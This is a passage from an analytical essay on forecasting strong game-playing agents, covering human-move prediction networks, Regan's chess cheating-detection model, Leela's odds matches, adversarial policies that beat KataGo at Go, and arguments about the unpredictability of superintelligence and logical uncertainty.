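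Earlier moves help with these predictions, as the chain rule would suggest. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when the network was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one, and that adding still earlier positions made no significant difference. *Otter* (2026) reports a larger effect on 1.1 million positions from slower games. Its full model, which uses the earlier moves and the clock, matched 55.2% of human moves, compared with 47.6% for a version given only the position.

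Matching human moves is a different skill from playing well. GPT-3.5, a language model, matched 53.7% of the moves in Monroe and colleagues' test, more than Maia-2 did, but other researchers measured GPT-3.5's rating against chess programs at only 1755. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, won all five games against a human rated above 2100 without searching ahead, yet it matches human moves only about 41% of the time.

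That last figure comes from *UniMaia* by Siu and Istead (2026), who adapted Leela's network to predict human moves from a written description of the players. They compared several predictors on Allie's test positions using two measures. The first is how often the human played the move that the predictor rated most likely. The second is the average probability that the predictor gave to the human's move, which is also how often a player would match the human by sampling moves from the predictor's probabilities.

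| Predictor | Likeliest move matches | Sampled move matches |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Maia | 50.4% | 38.2% |
| Maia-2 | 52.3% | 41.0% |
| UniMaia | 55.5% | 42.2% |
| UniMaia with extra training | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Allie | 56.4% | 44.1% |

Sampling loses about 10 to 13 percentage points in every row, much as it did in the three-move example.

Neither column measures calibration. Because the extra training raised the second number, Siu and Istead suggest that it improved calibration, but overconfidence can also raise that number. Suppose people choose between two moves 60% and 40% of the time. A forecaster who gives those probabilities assigns the move played an average probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A forecaster who is always certain of the first move averages 60%, despite being badly calibrated. The measure is not a proper scoring rule, so testing calibration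 requires comparing the stated probabilities with how often the moves are played.

### Regan's model and its checks

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, predicts human moves without training a network on them. His model starts from the values a strong chess program gives to the legal moves and estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one. Its main use is detecting players who cheat with a computer.

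The work began with a cheating accusation at the 2006 world championship match, which Regan (2012) recounts in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*. Vladimir Kramnik had matched the program Fritz on 29 of his last 32 moves in one game, but 21 of those moves were forced, and in five other positions several moves were equally good. Of the six informative moves left, Kramnik matched four and got two clearly wrong. Regan concluded that this agreement with Fritz was no better than chance. The same caution applies to every percentage above, since an easy set of positions raises everyone's score.

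In the version that Regan (2024) presents in *Time and Difficulty*, let p₁ be the probability of the program's best move, and let δ be how much worse another move is, on a suitable scale. The other move's probability is p₁ raised to the power k, where

k = exp[(δ/s)<sup>c</sup>].

A move as good as the best has δ = 0, so k = 1 and the two moves are equally likely to be played. The parameter s measures sensitivity, and a player with a smaller s notices smaller differences in value. The parameter c measures consistency, and a higher c makes big blunders rarer. A third parameter, left out here, adjusts for how a move's value changes as the program searches deeper.

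Suppose there are three moves, c is 1, and a player's s makes the probabilities of the two worse moves p₁² and p₁³. The probabilities must sum to 1, so p₁ + p₁² + p₁³ = 1, which gives about 54%, 30% and 16%. For a player with half that s, the exponents become 4 and 9, and the probabilities become 71%, 25% and 4%.

Regan fitted the model's parameters to games played in person from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating, at levels from 1025 to 2825. He chose them so that, at each level, the model's projections match, on average, how often players choose the program's top-ranked move and how much value they lose by choosing worse ones.

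Given this fit, a sampling player that drew its moves from the model would lose as much value per move, on average, as the people it imitates, at least in the positions those people faced. Regan describes this sampling as rolling a 1,000-sided die, with each move painted on a number of sides proportional to its probability. There is almost no gap between the player's average loss and the people's because the model, like an observer with unlimited computation, starts from the values of the moves.

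A fit to old games is only a weak check, so Regan also applies the model to other games. From the moves played at a strong 1979 tournament in Montreal, the model estimated the players' overall rating as 2575, give or take 50. Their actual average was 2621. Regan says that anyone who claims odds of 2,000 to 1 against an innocent explanation should be able to show 2,000 other players who matched the computer less.

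A further check came from Cyril Marzolo, who confessed in 2012 to cheating on most of the moves in four of the grandmaster Sébastien Feller's games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. On those 71 moves, the model projected that Feller would match the program Rybka 60.1% of the time, with a margin of 10.7 points, and he matched it 71.8% of the time. The difference is only just outside the margin, perhaps because the cheating relied on a different program. The value he lost differed from the projection by 3.37 standard deviations, which was a clearer sign of cheating. In his other five games, he matched Rybka less often than projected.

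These checks support the model's totals over many moves, which are what an investigator needs. They do not show that moves given a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. Regan's forecaster is also far stronger than the players it predicts, whereas someone watching Deep Blue is trying to predict a stronger player.

### Sampling a move or playing the likeliest one

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested what happens when a program trained only on weak players' games stops sampling its moves. From about a billion Lichess games played in 2023, they trained networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received each game only as a written list of moves, without the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

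A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the network plays. At temperature 1, the network samples moves from its unaltered probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely moves, and near zero the network almost always plays the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead scores about 93% against the weaker player.

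A network trained on players' moves can play better than they do because the players make different mistakes. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each chooses the wrong move in only one, a different one for each player. Each player is right two thirds of the time. In every position, two of the three choose the right move, so a network trained on all their moves gives it a probability of two thirds. If the network samples its moves from these probabilities, it is also right two thirds of the time. If it always plays the most likely move, it in effect takes a majority vote and is right every time. But if all three players go wrong in the same position, the vote goes wrong there too, and the network does no better than they do.

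The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass 1500 at any temperature. This may be because those players tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in its training games than in the weaker players' games, as we would expect if shared mistakes were the cause. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they compared only three sets of games and could measure variation only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames.

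To find where the improvement came from, they took 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players and had the program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after the move played and after moves sampled at temperature 1. Playing the most likely move instead of sampling added 2.15 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This is close to the two points per move that the earlier example assumed for Deep Blue. But adding up these gains over a game doesn't give the total change in the chance of winning, because the performance difference lemma requires values from playouts by the sampling player, and Stockfish's estimates assume much better play afterwards.

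So the claim that a predictor plays no better than its prediction allows depends on how it uses the prediction. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this claim for predictors that sample their moves from the predicted probabilities. A perfectly fitted network's probabilities are the average of its teachers' probabilities, so its expected result on a move is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in every position. If good endgame players supplied most of the endgame moves, sampling might beat every teacher, but the proof leaves that case open.

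If a player always chooses the likeliest move, its strength is limited by how often the forecast ranks a good move first. It can be much stronger than its teachers if their mistakes are scattered. It can't be stronger than an agent that never makes mistakes, because there are none to remove. In the three-move example, always playing the likeliest move still wins only half the time, because lowering the temperature gives the observer no information about which move wins. Yudkowsky's argument therefore still holds, since he was imitating Kasparov and his player sampled its moves instead of always choosing the likeliest. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

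### Networks that predict a stronger program

Leela Chess Zero provides the nearest real equivalent to a weaker observer watching Deep Blue. Its *policy network* gives each move a probability in a single calculation. The full program then searches many continuations before choosing a move. Monroe and colleagues explain that the network learns to predict the moves the search chooses. Both start from the same position, but the search works out more of its consequences. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, has the same two parts.

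Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included both programs, with and without search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). They also tested each program's *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a position and can choose a move by comparing the positions that the possible moves lead to.

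| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the usual formula, the policy networks would score only about 2% and 4% against the searches. Gaps like these follow from Yudkowsky's argument, although some of the difference may arise because the networks fit the searches' moves imperfectly. Sampling moves from the networks would probably widen the gaps. Monroe and colleagues' newer Leela network reached a rating of 2374 in a similar tournament by always playing its top-ranked move.

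The value networks did better than the policy networks in both programs, so estimates of who will win were more useful for choosing moves than forecasts of what the search would play. But they also took more computation. Monroe and colleagues estimated that checking every legal move takes about twenty times as much computation as a single forecast, and they found a smaller advantage of 92 points for their own network.

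Ruoss and colleagues compared the two approaches by training networks to imitate Stockfish. They had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second in positions from 10 million Lichess games. A small network trained to predict Stockfish's choice matched it 56.7% of the time and solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles. A network of the same size trained to predict the value of each move matched Stockfish 63.0% of the time and solved 83.3% of the puzzles. Much of this advantage seems to come from more training data, because each position supplies one best move but a value for every legal move. When the researchers gave both kinds of network equal amounts of data, most of the difference went away.

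Their best-known result, a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, also came from predicting values. A much larger network earned that rating by playing the move with the highest predicted value, so it doesn't measure the strength of a player built from move forecasts. The same network rated only 2299 against other programs, and the Stockfish setting it learned from rated 2711 in the tournament. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for the full Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but these come from a separate list for chess programs and can't be compared directly with 2895.

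All these networks had far more help than the observer in the thought experiment. Ruoss and colleagues' training set held about 530 million positions, and a network that learns from a strong program's choices on that scale becomes a strong player. Someone who plays two games of chess a year has seen few of Deep Blue's moves and learned little from them. The tournament therefore compares strong forecasters with still stronger agents. It also doesn't show whether a weak forecaster would be calibrated, because a match rate of 57% is compatible with good or bad calibration. Even a perfect forecaster's match rate would be well below 100%, since Leela's games include some deliberate randomness and many positions have several equally good moves.

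### What the figure for move 37 measured

In the second game of the 2016 match, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move astonished the commentators, and some took it for a mistake. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that David Silver, who led the research, later checked the program's calculations and found that it had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in ten thousand.

The one-in-ten-thousand figure was an estimate of how likely a human player was to make the move, and it came from a network trained on human games. People sometimes retell it as the chance that AlphaGo would make the move. AlphaGo used such estimates to decide which moves to examine first, and its search then rated this move above the others. A forecast of AlphaGo's own move would have had to take that search into account. Anyone who had used the human figure to predict AlphaGo's move would have had 13.3 bits of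 surprise when it appeared.

Even as a forecast of human play, one in ten thousand is less extraordinary than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were empty at that stage. If 200 of them each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played, a human would choose one of the 200 about 2% of the time. Most of those moves would be poor, and nobody could distinguish move 37 from them by its low probability alone.

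## What justifies confidence in the outcome, and when does it fail?

Yudkowsky would guess the same moves for Kasparov and for Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player consists of the probabilities he assigns to a win for Kasparov, a draw and a win for Mr. G, as he explained in *Belief in Intelligence*.

Even ten games can be evidence for or against such a belief. Suppose, ignoring draws, that an admirer gives Kasparov a 76% chance of winning each game, and a sceptic who thinks the players are equal gives him 50%. If Kasparov wins eight of the ten games, that result is about 6.6 times as probable on the admirer's view as on the sceptic's. If he wins only four, the result is about 15 times as probable on the sceptic's view.

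The observer can test the belief after the game, but he also needs a reason to hold it beforehand. He might know the player's past results, know of no weakness he could exploit, or know what the player wants and how it chooses its moves.

### A record of results

Chess players' results are usually summarised by Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is higher than another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

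1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, which is where the admirer's figure came from. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The expected score does not determine how many games are wins, draws and losses. A player who scores 91 points in 100 games may have won 91 and lost nine, or won 82 and drawn 18. Yudkowsky's three-way division therefore gives more information than a rating does.

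The formula can also turn results into a rating. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program started 31 games without one of its rooks, against people whose ratings averaged 2166. It scored 22 points, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points and therefore a performance rating of 2321.

A record of past games is the least demanding reason for confidence, because somebody who doesn't know the rules of chess could use ratings to forecast results. But the forecast assumes that the next game will resemble those in the record. It also assumes that one number can describe each player, so that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more easily.

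### No mistakes that the observer can foresee

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as *efficient* relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. It may still make errors you cannot predict. For example, a superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to expect that error and correct the estimate.

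Arbital compares this to share prices. Someone who thinks he can reliably predict 10% changes in a large company's share price over a month is almost certainly mistaken, even though the price may turn out to be badly wrong.

If an agent is efficient relative to the observer, he should not count on its mistakes, but to expect defeat he must also believe that it sees things he does not. In the three-move position, he thinks the knight move has a 50% chance of winning, which is the best he can find. An efficient agent must do at least that well as far as he can tell, but an agent that thought exactly as he does would meet this standard.

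How good you are at chess also matters. Arbital advises an ordinary player to treat a modern chess program as efficient, but makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think. According to Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, no unaided person can now detect a systematic tendency in chess engines to prefer anything but winning moves. These claims are compatible, since a grandmaster might find a better move in one position without being able to predict what sort of mistake the program will make in the next.

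Yudkowsky applied the idea to Go in March 2016, in the essay that became *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). He wrote it after AlphaGo's second victory over Lee Sedol and posted it while the program was winning the third game. Some professionals had thought that AlphaGo was making mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that they could no more see its mistakes than they could spot a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. He suggested imagining a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will win. An observer's probabilities for the machine's next move are then the same as his probabilities for which move wins, as in the three-move example.

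Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange play. Yudkowsky added a note saying the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He also proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit its flaws. He thought chess programs had passed this stage years earlier, but said it might last longer than he had expected.

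The original argument relied on very little evidence. A player can make errors and still win if the opponent fails to exploit them. Two or three wins against one opponent are some evidence of AlphaGo's strength, but very little evidence about whether anyone could ever predict its mistakes.

### Reasoning from the design

Deep Blue's programmers had a reason for confidence that most spectators lacked, because they knew how the machine searched through possible continuations. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* explains that this knowledge gave them a well-founded belief that the machine was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end.

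Suppose a chess program looks for a forced checkmate in three moves and outputs a move only after checking that every possible defence fails. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, three moves and the two replies between them can be played in roughly 24 million ways. The program's designer doesn't need to examine any of these sequences. She can check the code and be certain that any move the program outputs forces checkmate, even though she has no idea which move it will be.

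In logic, a *quantifier* is a phrase such as "for every move x". LessWrong gives the rule that an agent designing a successor should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. Similarly, Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that each modification a program makes to itself should carry a proof. People could then establish properties of the whole system without predicting the modifications.

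Deep Blue's design could not justify the same certainty. Its search usually stopped well before the end of the game and scored the positions it had reached by features that tend to lead to wins. The programmers knew from this what the machine was aiming for, but they needed games to find out how often it would succeed. The 1996 machine had the same aim but lost its match. A program may also not work as designed, as happened with the faulty rook move in 1997.

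*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers a harder case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Suppose that the agent and its successor both accept whatever they can prove in some formal theory T. To approve the successor, the agent would like to prove in T that everything T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. So if T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent agent of this kind can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor can approve only one that uses a still weaker theory.

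*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the opposite danger, in which agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but may put off a task forever because they can always do it later. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent when agents can reflect on their own reasoning, and offers two alternatives that avoid this. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still lists the obstacle among the difficulties of delegating safely to more capable successors.

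The designer of the puzzle program does not face this problem. Her program checks a finite number of chess positions, and she does not have to prove that her own mathematics is sound in order to trust the program.

### When the observer is wrong about the goal

Skill makes an outcome predictable only if we know what the player is trying to achieve. Let g be the observer's probability that a player wants to win, and suppose that otherwise the player wants to lose. Let s be the chance that the player gets the result it wants. Ignoring draws, its chance of winning is

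gs + (1 − g)(1 − s).

With g at 90% and s at 99%, the chance of winning is about 89%. More skill would barely raise it, because the chance of winning approaches g as s approaches 1. However strong the player is, the observer cannot be much more confident of the result than of the player's goal.

Smaller misunderstandings about the goal can also mislead observers. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of whether it won by half a point or fifty. Observers who expected a strong player to build a large lead in territory could therefore misjudge its position. Yudkowsky first gave this explanation for why the games looked even, but after the fourth game he thought the cause might instead be a quirk of the program's search.

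According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela's play in Jerusalem was based on the assumption that its opponents were strong enough to score 50% with an extra rook. So if the opening went badly, it often allowed an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on. A spectator who knew only that Leela was playing to win would have expected it to keep playing against a weak opponent.

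### Games in which skill runs out

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. The perfect player is efficient relative to everyone, its goal is clear, and it may have beaten thousands of beginners, but none of this justifies expecting it to beat an opponent who also makes no mistakes.

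More intelligence can also be useless on an unsolved problem. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a landscape with an inaccessible peak surrounded by a perfectly flat valley. A lock with an eight-digit code is like this if a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. With 100 guesses, a child and a supercomputer each have a one-in-a-million chance of opening it.

Chaos can limit skill even when the rules are simple and everyone knows them. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a frictionless ball bouncing among three round disks. Two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit slightly different parts of its curved edge, so they leave at slightly different angles. If the disks have radius R and are at least a distance L apart, the gap between the balls grows by a factor of at least 2L/R before they reach the next disk.

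With disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After twelve bounces, an initial error the width of an atom (10<sup>−10</sup> metres) has grown to

5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball would hit the centre of the disk, the other would miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better by measuring more precisely.

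Better instruments help little. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to the same size within four bounces, so measuring a million times more precisely lets us predict only eight or nine more bounces. We should not expect any player, however intelligent, to make the ball hit a chosen disk on the twentieth bounce.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's calculation, adds that the statistics of chaotic motion may be predictable even when the exact path is not. So before expecting a skilled agent to fail, an observer has to ask whether the agent can reach its goal without making the impossible prediction.

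A player's record is particularly useful in games of chance, because it already includes the effects of luck. Suppose a backgammon player has won 55% of a very large number of games against similar opponents. The observer should give her a 55% chance in the next game, however well she plays. Over 100 games, her chance of winning more than half is about 82%.

### Starting without a piece

Handicap games separate the strength of a player from the strength of its position. In a chess game at "knight odds" or "rook odds", the stronger side starts without that piece. A record of ordinary games does not include such games, and even a player that makes no mistakes may lose if it starts in a losing position.

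In March 2024, a version of Leela with an ordinary network lost a match at knight odds to the grandmaster David Navara. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) then reported that a network specialised for such games had beaten another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, two losses and two draws. By contrast, the program Komodo Dragon had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in its matches against grandmasters. In December, the specialised network beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

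The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reported several later results in online discussions, including *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a thread with Uri Blass and others, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the table, "blitz" means three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, and "slow" means at least an hour plus 30 seconds per move. The matches against Navara and Liang mixed blitz with other fast games.

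| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Pace | Leela's wins / draws / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, ordinary network | David Navara | Fast | 2 / 2 / 6 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast | 6 / 7 / 1 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Slow | 1 / 5 / 2 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Blitz | 8 / 1 / 0 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 13 / 2 / 1 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 7 / 5 / 2 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem | Slow | 18 / 8 / 5 |

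Benjamin, rated only 2473, won his match, while Caruana, then ranked second in the world, did not win a game. Time to think seems to explain most of this difference. Kaufman reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that before Nakamura's match, players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 blitz games at knight odds against the same version. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but 2321 at the slow pace in Jerusalem.

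An observer who knew that Leela was playing to win could not have predicted from that who would win these matches. Both of its networks played to win, but one lost clearly to Navara and the other beat an equally rated player. A move that is strong in ordinary chess may also be a poor choice for a player who starts a piece down. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has studied these games, wrote on his website that playing the best moves matters much less in odds chess than creating and maintaining tension. The program often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up more pawns, to get a chance of winning.

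Leela can win at rook odds because people make mistakes in complicated positions. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it, beat Leela at these odds, and some lost with 90–92%. The extra rook was enough to win if the person played almost perfectly.

After these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a slow match at rook odds would be even for a person rated about 2400, and one at knight odds for a person rated about 2600. An observer can use these figures much like ordinary ratings. With a rook's advantage, someone rated 2000 is 400 points below the break-even level and should expect to score about 9%. This is a rough guide, because it assumes the handicap is worth the same number of points to everybody.

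Larger handicaps show the limits of this confidence. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. Titled players tried for days to get a winning score over 30 fast games, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14. Kaufman was sure every additional minute would have made Leela's results worse.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

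Players can also beat a much stronger program without a handicap, by learning to provoke a particular mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacker learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

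The attacker won 97.3% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that level. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which could take over an hour on good home equipment, the attacker's win rate fell, but only to 72%.

The attacker is weak enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

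Elo ratings cannot describe these results. To score 97.3% against KataGo, the attacker would need a rating about 620 points higher, which would put it far above every professional, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo's excellent record came from games against opponents who did not know how to exploit this weakness, so it was not evidence of how KataGo would do against one who did.

The attack also shows that KataGo is not efficient even relative to some people. After studying the attacker's games, one of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. He only needed to predict one kind of mistake, though he could not have predicted all of KataGo's moves.

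KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against an improved network that examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, it won 47% of its games against the same network when that network examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none withstood newly trained attackers:

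- **More training on the attack.** One new attacker beat KataGo's strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, using a different trick that made it give away two stones. Another beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender reliably beat the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
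- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design originally used for images. It also lost to attacks on ring-shaped groups.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one. People can easily see how to defend against them, but the programs did not learn a defence that covered the whole family.

KataGo had the same goal and used the same search in these games as in the ones it won. It lost because it evaluated one kind of position incorrectly. An observer who relied on its design to predict a win would therefore have needed to know that its evaluations were accurate in every position an opponent could create, which is much harder than knowing that they are usually accurate.

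A spectator can still be very confident that KataGo will beat a randomly chosen opponent. If 1% of players know the attack and win 90% of their games with it, and KataGo beats everybody else, its chance of winning is about 99.1%. But the spectator should take an offer to bet on beating KataGo as evidence that the person making it knows the attack, so the 99.1% figure doesn't apply to that person.

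### What a proof of unpredictability excludes

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a short proof that people cannot predict the decisions of a superintelligence. It extends the argument about predicting Deep Blue to all decisions. Anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same ones, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

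Like the chess argument, the proof rules out only predicting every decision. Suppose a strong player differs from a weak one only in spotting a rare type of sacrifice, which is available in one position in a hundred. The weak player can predict 99% of the strong player's moves but will still lose more often.

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and says that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. He also thinks we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. His proof of unpredictability is therefore compatible with calibrated forecasts of moves and with confidence about the result.

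The proof does not establish his further conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. The designer of the puzzle program cannot predict its moves, but she can prove that every one of them forces checkmate. It is much harder to determine whether anyone could prove something similar about the safety of a superintelligence, but the impossibility of predicting its every action does not rule out such a proof.

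Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a designer has to understand only one program, and she can choose to build one whose behaviour she can check.

Vinge goes further, claiming that a future with greater-than-human intelligences is unknowable. Yampolskiy quotes two people who disagreed. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought some predictions would remain possible, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected that we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that because people would create the first superintelligences, we could list a fairly small number of values they might plausibly have, and predict that the world would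 settle into a state that one of those values favours.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and called it "ridiculous" to say that we could make no useful predictions. He replied that we could at least exclude some possibilities, for instance with the laws of physics.

Both replies seem right as objections to Vinge's claim that we can know nothing. But Bostrom has no record of superintelligent minds, and his prediction about values depends on knowing what they will want. If five sets of values were equally plausible and led to five different worlds, he could not give any of those worlds much more than a 20% chance, however capable the superintelligence was. Nielsen's exclusions do not depend on what the superintelligence wants. Like the limit on predicting pinball, they hold for any agent if our physics is correct, but we can learn from them only what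 it cannot do.

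## Which theory of probability can hold both beliefs?

The chess observer's beliefs violate standard probability theory. Suppose he has a printout of Deep Blue's program, and let φ be the sentence "from this position, the program outputs the rook move". If φ is true, it follows from the printout by a long mechanical calculation. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The observer is certain of the printout, so if φ is true, he must be certain of it too, even if he hasn't done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows even from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

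Without the printout, he could be unsure of Deep Blue's moves. But he would still have to know which moves win, so he would expect the sampling player to do as well as Deep Blue.

### Requirements that a person could meet

The statistician Leonard Savage helped found the theory that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he criticized the theory because it would require a person offered a bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted a theory that took the effort of thinking into account.

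The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in the same issue of the journal, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". Under the standard theory, a person must be certain of every logical truth, but Hacking requires certainty only about truths the person knows. He also relaxes the rule that if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. In his version, the rule applies only once the person knows that A and B exclude each other. Pettigrew developed his more lenient verdict on the chess observer's bets from this proposal.

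In the three-move position, Hacking's requirements allow the observer to give the moves 50%, 30% and 20% and still be certain that the agent will win, because he has not worked out which move wins. But they also allow 1%, 1% and 98%. Garrabrant and colleagues object to this kind of remedy because it does not specify what the probabilities should be before anyone finds the proof.

The observer could use ranges of probability instead of exact numbers. The reader who treated chess as a problem of asymmetric information proposed something like this, with one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it. The ranges have to be very wide to fit the observer's belief about the result. Suppose Deep Blue can win only by finding the one right move on each of 45 turns, and the observer gives it a 95% chance of winning. The upper end of his range for the right move must then average at least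 0.95<sup>1/45</sup>, or about 99.9%, per turn. Since he does not know which move is right, he has to give every plausible move a range that reaches almost to certainty. These ranges would be consistent with his belief that he will lose, but they would discard the evidence in his records about which moves are likelier.

Yudkowsky replied that someone who trades this way passes up sure gains. For example, the observer refused to sell two tickets for a total of £1.20, although only one of them could pay £1. This is a good objection to someone who considers each offer separately. But standard theories of interval probability let the observer value the two tickets together at exactly £1, so he could accept if he saw both offers at once.

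### Probabilities that change through thought

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem of logical omniscience by 1950. In "Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge" (1977), he used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thought alone. Chess was a natural application because a machine's estimate of its chances changes as it searches, even though the position stays the same.

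Suppose a sacrifice works only if all four of the opponent's defences fail. A player who has not analysed them thinks each has an independent 50% chance of failing, so he gives the sacrifice a 1 in 16 chance of working. If he finds that the first defence fails, his estimate rises to 1 in 8. After three failed defences it is 1 in 2, and if he then finds that the fourth defence holds, it drops to zero. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for these changes, because he could have deduced the final answer from the start.

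Good also replied to Savage's complaint about the work of calculating. He distinguished ordinary rationality from "Type II rationality", which allows for the time and effort of thinking, so a person can sensibly stop before working out the digit of π.

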